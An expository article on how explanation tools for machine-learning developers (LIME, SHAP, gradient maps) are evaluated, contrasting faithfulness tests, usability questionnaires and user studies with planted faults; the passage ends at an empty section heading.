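# Can user studies with practitioners validate tools that explain models to developers?

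## What explanation tools show developers, and what needs validating

In machine learning, an explanation tool is software that shows which features a model's output depends on. These can be input features, such as a word in a message, a column in a table or a region of an image, or internal features, which are patterns of activity inside a neural network. Most tools in everyday use score each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction, which researchers call feature attribution. The intended users are practitioners, people who build, test, maintain or audit models or software as their work. In a user study, researchers give people such a tool and a task to do with it, then record how they do. Whether such a study can validate the tool depends on what its makers claim about it, and those claims may differ considerably.

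*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a case in which a developer would want an explanation tool. The researchers trained a classifier to sort messages from an archive of online discussion groups into two classes, "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages held back from training, and a developer who saw only that number would probably ship it. LIME, the explanation tool the paper introduces, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either class. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above chance. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version, which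 did worse on the held-back messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who went by held-back accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong classifier, while the words LIME listed would have given that developer a reason to repair or reject it.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation describes what drove a single prediction, such as the words that pushed one message towards "Atheism", while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Developers have to decide whether to ship the whole model, but LIME and many other popular tools give local explanations, so somebody has to choose which predictions to inspect. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks a small set of predictions whose explanations together cover the most important features with little repetition. The set can still miss a feature that matters only for a rare kind of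 input.

Some models need no separate tool, at least in principle. In a generalized additive model the output is a constant plus one curve per feature,

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

and a developer can plot each curve and see what the model does with, say, a patient's age across its whole range. Short rule lists and small decision trees are readable in much the same way. The readability wears off with size, as Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, point out: a tree with a great many nodes is transparent and still hard to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that someone has to check. Researchers had regarded attention weights, the numbers by which a language model weighs the words in front of it, as a built-in explanation,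 until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

For most neural networks and large ensembles of trees, the developer has to add an explanation after training. LIME treats the model as a black box. To explain one message, it generates thousands of copies with some of the words deleted, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Gradient maps require access to the network itself. The simplest kind computes how much the class score would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly, and displays the result as a heat map. Integrated Gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a "baseline" image, which represents the absence of content, to the real one. GradCAM uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional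 layer, so it highlights regions rather than single pixels. Newer tools, such as sparse autoencoders, split a network's activity into separate patterns and show internal features.

Practitioners seem to choose explanation methods more for convenience and popularity than for the research behind them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of these methods. Of the respondents, 71% had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques within that class. Just over half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and only 29% because it had rigorous research behind it.

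### What a Shapley score contains

One of the best-known attribution methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. In SHAP the players are the features and the proceeds are the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the model has only the features in the set $S$ to go on, and let $d$ be the number of features. The credit due to feature $i$ is then

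$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are added in random order. A Shapley score is therefore the average change in the output when a feature is added, over all possible orders.

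For example, suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a message comes from the atheism group, and only two words, A and B, affect it. The output is 0.2 when neither word is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 0.3 when only B is known, and 0.8 when both are known.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
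| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two scores add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values have it while also giving no credit to a missing feature and never reducing a feature's credit when its contribution grows. Computing Shapley values directly takes too long when there are many features, because the number of feature sets doubles with each feature added. SHAP therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to simplify the calculation.

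Now suppose that A is the word "Posting". Its score is 0.4, just as it would be if A were "atheist". A developer needs some knowledge of the subject to tell whether the score reflects a sensible reason or an accident of data collection. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) describe a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors consider these patients to be at high risk and treat them aggressively, which would explain why they did well in the records. The pattern was true of past patients who received that care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can go without treatment. A software developer may well not know how doctors treat these patients. In the 22 interviews that Hong and colleagues held with practitioners in industry, people in different roles often made sense of a model by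 comparing their ideas of how it worked, and a tool's score is only one input to that discussion.

Explanations also depend on how a tool represents an absent feature. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with an average over plausible values, often assuming that the features are independent. Other methods substitute a fixed baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the baseline can matter with a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither answer is wrong. Methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods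 on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The developer also can't tell from a score what will happen after a repair. In the two-word example, deleting A from the message lowers the output by 0.5, not 0.4, because A has a larger effect when B is present. The effect of retraining without A is even harder to predict. Ribeiro and colleagues report that when message headers were removed from the discussion-group data, the classifier relied instead on the names of frequent posters, which would work no better on new data.

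### Five claims that need different evidence

People who recommend an explanation tool may mean any of five things by it, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

| Claim | Meaning | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation accurately describes what the model computes | Experiments on the model |
| Usability | People can operate the tool easily and are satisfied with it | User study |
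| Understanding | People come away with a correct idea of how the model behaves | User study |
| Decision quality | People reach the right judgement or repair more often | User study with a known right answer |
| Better outcome | The resulting model or software works better | Tests of the repaired product, or records of its use |

Unusually, the LIME paper tested several of these separately. Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness without human participants. They trained simple classifiers that could use at most ten features for any one input, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. To test decisions, they showed crowd workers explanations of the two religion classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world; most chose correctly. To test outcomes, they had crowd workers mark words for deletion over three rounds and retrained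 the classifier after each round, and its accuracy on the web pages rose. None of these workers needed to know any machine learning, because ordinary knowledge is enough to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The result is therefore encouraging for this task, but it is weak evidence about tasks where the fault is less obvious.

A fourth experiment, closer to a developer's work, involved 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but some of it may come from seeing the same pictures twice, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. For this reason, Davis, Glenski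 and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend a stronger design. Everyone does the same task with the model's output, and only a randomly chosen group also gets the explanation. If the two groups do equally well, the claim that the explanation is useful has failed.

A user study can directly test usability, understanding and decision quality. It can also test the outcome if the researchers measure what the participants produced, as Ribeiro and colleagues did. Jacovi and Goldberg give two reasons why it cannot test faithfulness. First, people who already knew how the model arrived at its output would not need an explanation, so participants can judge only how convincing an explanation is (its plausibility). Second, an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the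 model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had no particular influence on any prediction. A developer who used the same display to decide which words to remove from the training data would be choosing them at random.

Testing faithfulness therefore requires researchers to change the model or its input and check whether the explanation fits the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, which destroys what the network has learned. An explanation of what the network has learned should then change beyond recognition. Plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced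 practically the same maps as before. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible. A participant in a user study could easily have found any of these maps convincing.

Another common approach is erasure. If the highest-scoring features really drive the prediction, removing them should change the output a good deal (comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should change it little (sufficiency). The accepted measures do not always agree, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats validating faithfulness as an open problem,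 because researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly and every proxy for it rests on its own assumptions. Results can also be mixed for a single method. When researchers intervened on a model's internal features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), SHAP scores correlated moderately with how much a feature mattered (about 0.26) and almost not at all with the direction of its effect. It therefore seems more sensible to ask, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task than to expect a yes or no.

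A faithful explanation may still be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of an explanation that correctly identifies the applicant's age as what would have to change to reverse a decision. Their survey also suggests that people can rate explanation tools highly without having checked the explanations. About 44% of respondents said explanation methods had helped them significantly and a further 32% said moderately, but 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

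### How often anyone tests with people

The usual terms for this testing come from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

- In application-grounded evaluation, the real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For a debugging tool this means practitioners looking for faults in a model.
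- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay participants might see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- In functionally-grounded evaluation nobody takes part. Researchers compute a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains.

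Evaluations lower on the list cost less but give less direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy it uses, or when a method is still immature or a human experiment would be unethical. They also hold that "evaluation should match the claimed contribution", so researchers who claim that a tool helps developers find faults should watch developers try to find them. Lay participants are cheaper and more numerous, but they lack developers' debugging habits, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list the user's expertise among the factors likely to affect what kind of explanation works. Tests of faithfulness also involve no participants, but they are not a substitute for a user study, because they check whether an explanation reflects how the model works, which no user study can establish.

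Few papers on explainable AI report testing with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the Scopus database. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. The team read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the whole collection. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", but the published search terms do not include "user study". The search would have missed a paper that used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

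A narrower count by Moshkovitz and colleagues found a slightly higher share. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. In a small check, the model's answers matched the authors' own 88% of the time. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) reviewed 108 papers and found no consensus on how to evaluate explanations. Many evaluations covered only particular properties or relied on the researchers' own sense of what a good explanation looks like.

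Existing human studies are often weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students to stand in for pilots, doctors or security specialists. Many also asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable.

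## Choosing what to measure: usability, understanding or decisions

Researchers who only ask participants whether a method is explainable collect an opinion, which is the weakest measure available. They could also test what participants have understood, or score the decisions participants make with the tool against a known answer. The stronger measures take more work, so many researchers stop before measuring decisions and assume, on poor evidence, that a tool people like and understand will also help them decide.

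### Questionnaires

The best-known usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote at Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986. Participants rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones are critical. An odd item therefore earns the answer minus 1, and an even item earns 5 minus the answer. The sum, multiplied by 2.5, is a score between 0 and 100. A developer who has just tried an explanation tool might answer like this:

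| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it frequently | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 5. Its functions are well integrated | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
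| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The points add up to 28, so the score is 28 × 2.5 = 70, which is not a percentage. The midpoint in the usual reference tables is 68, so 70 is only slightly better than average. The first statement suits some debugging tools badly, because a developer might need them only before a release. Researchers can leave out any one statement and multiply the points by 100/36 instead of 2.5. Across 9,156 completed questionnaires, this changed the average score by less than one point, whichever statement was left out.

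HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), a reviewers' checklist, notes that Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Later research has repeatedly found a high reliability, about 0.90. Reliability here means that the answers to the ten statements are consistent with one another, and someone who misreads every chart can still give very consistent answers. In the example, the statement about confidence earns the most points, and it would do so even if the confidence were unjustified.

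NASA-TLX, which a group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed, measures workload. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. In the full version they also go through all 15 possible pairs of these and pick the more important one in each. The number of times they pick item $i$ is its weight $w_i$, and with ratings $r_i$ the overall workload is

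$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i .$$

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and use the unweighted ratings. For an explanation tool, it is hard to say whether a higher or lower rating is better. A developer who studies an explanation carefully will probably report more mental demand than one who glances at it, but may well make a better decision.

Trust scales have a similar problem. On the eight-statement scale in *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants score higher if they agree that they can count on the app to be correct all the time. A working explanation tool should lower that score when the model has a fault. In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the researchers wanted trust to fall. Bad explanations can also raise trust. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites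 an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones.

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Participants rate whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough, which are matters of opinion. They also rate whether it shows them how accurate the tool is and lets them judge when to trust it, both of which researchers could test directly. Such scales are not always as reliable as the SUS. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combined the satisfaction scale with a scale for trust in automation, whose reliability was 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust, compared with the usual minimum of 0.70.

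### Tests of understanding

The easiest test of understanding is a quiz on the display, but a participant can pass it and still have a wrong idea of the model. In the message classifier with two words, A has a Shapley score of 0.4, B has a score of 0.2, and the output with both words is 0.8. A participant who answers that A matters twice as much as B has read the display correctly. If the researchers then ask what the model would output without A, the natural answer is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The correct answer is 0.3, because A has a larger effect when B is present.

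Asking participants to predict the model's output on new inputs, which researchers call simulation, is therefore a better test, but it still differs from a developer's work. Someone who has learned that the word "Posting" pushes the religion classifier towards atheism can predict its output quite well without noticing that this is a fault.

The form of the questions also matters, because participants can guess a multiple-choice answer or recognize one they could not have produced themselves. For this reason, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues made six of the nine questions in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) open-ended, and gave the other three at least four options plus "I don't know". Some questions covered facts about the display, and others required a prediction, or an explanation in the participant's own words. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of the open answers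 to check that they agreed, and one of them marked the rest. No validated questionnaire existed for this purpose, so the scores are useful for comparing people within the study but not for comparing studies.

### Decisions, time and repairs

To score decisions, researchers need to know the right answer, so they usually plant a fault in the data or the model. They also need a comparison group that works with its ordinary tools or with a placebo explanation, a display that contains no information about the model.

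Counting the faults that participants find is only useful if the researchers also count false alarms. Suppose a model has four planted faults and two developers each find all four. One reports five problems in total and the other reports twenty. Colleagues working from the longer list would investigate sixteen problems that don't exist.

Ship-or-reject judgements have the same weakness. If eight of ten models are faulty, a participant who rejects all ten is right 80% of the time without looking at any of them. An explanation that only made people more suspicious would then appear to help. Researchers can avoid this by separately reporting the share of faulty models that participants rejected and the share of sound models they accepted, which would be 100% and 0% for the participant who rejected all ten.

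Task time means little without accuracy. In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, participants who spent longer were more likely to answer correctly, so a tool that made everyone faster might also have made them less accurate. It makes sense to compare times only for correct answers, or at least to report accuracy alongside time.

The quality of the repair is the most demanding of the four measures and the closest to what an employer would care about. Researchers retrain or edit the model as the participant proposes, then test the result. Whether the repair appears to work can depend on the choice of test data. The repair that Ribeiro and colleagues made to the religion classifier, for instance, would have looked like a failure if judged only on the held-back messages. Researchers should also check that the repair has not made the model worse at something it used to do well.

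### Why ratings and quizzes fail to predict decisions

Buçinca and colleagues tested directly whether the easier measures predict the harder ones. Their participants were crowd workers, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. The AI could explain its answer either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. Workers who received explanations saw both kinds.

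In one experiment, 183 workers did a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real one. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 workers did the real task of deciding for themselves whether the plate was over the limit. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
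|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share of workers who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: share of workers who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The results of the proxy task did not suggest that the two kinds of explanation would lead to different decisions, and they showed the opposite preference from the real task. In the real task, workers preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, workers who saw the list answered the two-choice question no better than by guessing. Someone debugging a model cares most about the cases where the model is wrong.

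Workers who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than those who saw only recommendations, and they also decided more accurately (74% against 68%). The ratings were therefore a good guide to whether to explain at all, but a poor guide to which explanation to choose. However, if the AI was right 75% of the time, as in the proxy experiment, a worker who accepted every recommendation would have done just as well as those who saw explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Still, judging plates of food for ten minutes is very different from debugging, and the effects may differ in size for developers.

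Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. Nobody can predict the AI's decision without studying the explanation, so the proxy task forces people to pay attention. In the real task they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and a developer with a release due can do the same. The researchers suspect that people skipped the ingredient lists, which workers in the proxy experiment had rated as more demanding.

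Ratings also seem to depend on what participants already know. Verheyden and colleagues tested FairAware, a dashboard that displays four measures of fairness for an algorithm that suggests job vacancies. The participants were 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers, none recruited for technical skill. The researchers had generated the data and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they could check the answers. Participants took the nine-question test before and after using the dashboard, rated their own understanding, and named the group that was worst off on an attribute of their choice.

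Participants' ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores. Those who were already familiar with fairness measures rated their understanding much higher (a correlation of 0.51) but did hardly any better on the test (0.20, which could be chance). Those who reported a heavy workload rated their understanding lower, but workload had no clear relation to test scores. Familiarity could easily inflate ratings in studies of debugging tools too, where only some participants have used similar charts for years. Verheyden and colleagues had no developers in their sample, but Kaur and colleagues (2020) also saw data scientists trust explanation tools whose output they had misread.

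Of the 70 participants in this study, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" where the answer should have been "female", and accepting all of these would have raised the success rate from 60% to 80%. The study also found that neither rated nor tested understanding predicted who would succeed; only time on the task did. Verheyden and colleagues think this is because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst. A participant can read off the answer without knowing what the measures mean, and might then fail at a harder task, such as choosing between two measures that conflict. A good score on an easy decision is therefore weak evidence that participants would make harder decisions well.

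Participants' ratings of single components were an equally uneven guide to how useful those components were. Seven participants said that a graph of possible causes had helped them most, but only two of them used it for its intended task. But those who named the main page as most helpful scored higher on the test than everyone else (58% against 39%).

Software developers also misjudge their own performance. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI coding tools on 246 tasks. The 16 developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. In a follow-up, METR (2026), the research organization behind the trial, concluded that newer tools probably do speed developers up. It could not say by how much, because many developers avoided tasks they might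 have to do without AI. METR still regards self-reported speed-ups as potentially quite unreliable.

### Tool papers that stop at ratings

Papers that introduce tools for developers often report ratings or unscored tasks, then claim that the tool is effective. Three of them show how much the claims can differ from the results.

iNNspector is a system for inspecting neural networks at several levels, from a whole family of models down to single neurons. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, describe their evaluation as "proving its effectiveness and usability". It had four participants, two of whom had already taken part in the interviews that set the requirements for the system. They worked through prepared tasks while the researchers stood by to help, and all four reached the goals of the two main tasks in 22 to 40 minutes. They then filled in a home-made questionnaire, which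 took ideas from the SUS and NASA-TLX but has no reference scores. Most said that the system was an improvement on their usual way of working. However, nobody did the same tasks with their usual tools, so this comparison rested on memory and imagination.

An optional third task came closer to a test of decisions. Participants found an unsuitable activation function that cut off all negative values in a layer of a model. But the researchers had given them a corrected version of the model for comparison, which a developer looking for an unknown fault would not have. The study supports the claim that four people trained in this area could operate iNNspector with help available and expected it to save them time, but it does not show that developers find more faults with it.

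NeuralVis displays the layers of an image classifier and lets users switch off individual filters, the parts of the network that respond to particular visual patterns. In *NeuralVis* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2019), ten master's students in software engineering described a network's structure, drew digits for it to classify, compared its responses to two inputs, and highlighted the features that they thought had determined a prediction. All ten finished within an hour, which supports the claim that students can carry out these operations in that time. The paper's abstract concludes that the tool can help developers identify the critical features, but the researchers never checked whether the highlighted features were critical. They took the participants' division of filters into important and useless ones as proof of insight. Because the tool can switch filters off, they could easily have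 tested whether switching off the highlighted filters changed the prediction more than switching off the same number at random.

AnomalyExplainer is a chatbot that finds suspicious entries in system logs and explains them in words and visualizations. Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyExplainerBot*, had 13 people, most of them in technical jobs, try it and answer a questionnaire. Ten found the chatbot easy or very easy to use, which is fair evidence of usability for this group. They also claim that it improved understanding of anomalies, but the only evidence for this is the participants' own opinion. Seven participants said they somewhat trusted the predictions. In a separate test the underlying classifier had missed 9% of the anomalies, so partial trust may have been about right, but the questionnaire could not show whether it was. The researchers had logs with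 known labels, so they could have included some that the classifier got wrong and counted how many participants noticed.

The visualizations did worse. Seven participants did not use them or did not find them useful, and several comments mentioned that the visualizations timed out or displayed raw code. Some participants may never have seen them working, so this result does not show that such visualizations are unhelpful.

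A defender of these papers could reasonably argue that usability is the right thing to test in an early prototype. A trial of decision quality with AnomalyExplainer would mostly have measured the timeouts. Small studies are also good at finding problems that the makers can fix. Of the four iNNspector participants, two ran into bugs and three wanted a table of the model's errors by class, which Spinner and colleagues added afterwards. A five-person pilot by Verheyden and colleagues exposed five design problems, including warnings that nobody noticed and an example that led people to misread a measure. They changed the dashboard before testing it with 70 people. Cost matters too, and Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow the development of new methods.

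The reply justifies a small usability study, but not the word "effective" in an abstract. If people can operate a prototype, it is ready for a test of how it affects their decisions. That effect is unknown until someone runs the test.

### Judging explanations by what they lead people to do

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the whole field to move towards the stronger measures. Their position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argues that research on explaining models has enough methods but lacks criteria for success, and proposes actionability as the criterion. Work is actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose outside interpretability research.

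They judge this on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. "Could inform safety research" is low, and instructions that an engineer could follow are high. Validation is how well the researchers have tested whether the action helps. A tool paper that names a clear use, such as finding mislabelled training data, but offers only satisfaction ratings would be fairly high on concreteness and low on validation.

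Orgad and colleagues also object to "grading on a curve", their term for comparing explanation methods only with each other. They want each method compared with what an engineer would otherwise do. For instance, an engineer who wants to change a language model's behaviour can rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which these approaches often beat methods based on the model's internals. When an explanation is meant to support a human decision, they call for experiments with people, since earlier work suggests that explanations do not reliably improve performance.

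Under this definition, the comparison group in a user study should keep everything it normally works with, such as test sets, lists of errors and now AI coding assistants, because a tool may be better than no tool and still add nothing to a developer's usual routine. By the same definition, an explanation has not changed a decision if participants would have rejected the model anyway because of its errors, even if they liked the explanation.

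The main objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who made this argument for curiosity-driven research in 2025. Some of their own examples support him. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that stores values under keys. They recommended no action, but others later used the idea to develop methods for editing a model's stored facts. A strict demand for immediate usefulness might have discouraged such work.

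Orgad and colleagues reply that they aren't asking for every paper to be actionable straight away, only for the field to keep track of whether its insights lead to anything. This seems reasonable, though it leaves open how long a line of research may go without results. In any case, the objection applies only to work that makes no practical claim, such as a description of how a network stores facts, which doesn't need a user study. Researchers who say their tool helps developers debug have made a claim about developers, and can test it.

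The minimum adequate measure depends on the claim:

| Claim | Minimum adequate measure |
|---|---|
| People can operate the tool | Set tasks completed without help, plus a standard questionnaire such as the SUS |
| People like the explanations | Satisfaction scale, reported as opinion |
| The tool reduces workload | NASA-TLX and accuracy on the same tasks with the tool and with the usual one |
| People can read the display | Quiz with a marking key, including open questions |
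| People understand the model | Predictions of its output on new inputs, compared with a group that saw no explanation |
| People trust the model to the right degree | Share of correct outputs accepted and share of wrong outputs rejected |
| Developers find more faults | Known faults found and false alarms, compared with a group using its ordinary tools |
| Developers make better release decisions | Share of faulty models rejected and share of sound models accepted, with the same comparison |
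| Developers work faster | Measured time at equal or better accuracy, with the same comparison |
| The repaired model is better | Its performance on new data, including tasks it did well before, compared with repairs made without the tool |

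## Setting the task: planted faults and control conditions

To set a debugging task with a known answer, researchers choose a kind of fault and plant it. They confirm that the model has learned the fault and that the explanation shows it, then ask participants for a decision. Without these checks, it is hard to tell whether participants who miss the fault overlooked it, the explanation didn't show it, or the model never learned it.

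### Kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by where they enter:

| Where the fault enters | Examples | How researchers can plant it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A background that gives away the class; wrong labels | Paste every bird onto a sky; flip 10% of the labels |
| Model parameters | Weights reset by accident; a layer frozen during training | Replace the top layer's trained weights with random ones |
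| Test inputs | Inputs of an unfamiliar kind; images prepared differently from the training images | Show the model dog breeds that were not in its training data |

The choice of fault largely decides whether participants need an explanation. A model with reset weights gives wrong answers, and Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that a developer who monitors ordinary performance figures will notice this anyway. Explanations are more useful when a model gives right answers for wrong reasons, as the religion classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues did. Researchers usually create such a model by putting a misleading cue into the training data and letting the model learn it as a shortcut.

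### Has the model learned the fault?

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo forest with no animals. It gave the label paired with the background in training 97% of the time, so the background alone was enough to determine its answer. This test doesn't show what the network would do with a bird in a bamboo forest, where the two cues conflict.

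A later measure covers that case. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for a cue that accompanied class $j$ in the training data:

$$\text{score} = P\bigl(\text{model answers } j \text{ with the cue added} \mid \text{model did not answer } j \text{ without it}\bigr).$$

Suppose a hospital's tag appeared on all the training X-rays of children before puberty. The researchers take 200 X-rays that the model puts in other age groups and add the tag to each. If the model now puts 180 of them in the pre-puberty group, its score for that cue is 0.90. In the study, a model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 on every cue tested.

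Idahl and colleagues recommend the simpler check of testing the model on the original data, where it should do much worse if it relies on the planted cue. They also define coverage and productivity, two properties that make a model likely to pick up a cue. If $a$ of the $n$ training examples contain the cue, its coverage is $a/n$. Its productivity is the largest share of those $a$ examples that have the same label. In the religion classifier's training data, the word "Posting" had a coverage of 0.22 and a productivity of 0.99. A model may never learn a cue that has low coverage or is harder to use than the intended way of solving the task.

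A planted cue should also be natural enough that participants can't find it by reading the data. Idahl and colleagues criticize an earlier data set in which the word "text" appeared at a random place in every positive film review and "video" in every negative one. The sentences were ungrammatical, so anyone who read a few would notice. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review that contained the word "movie". The remaining reviews were still normal sentences, but "movie" now occurred only in positive ones. A language model trained on these reviews was right on 47.5% of the test reviews containing "movie", which is no better than guessing.

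### Does the explanation show it?

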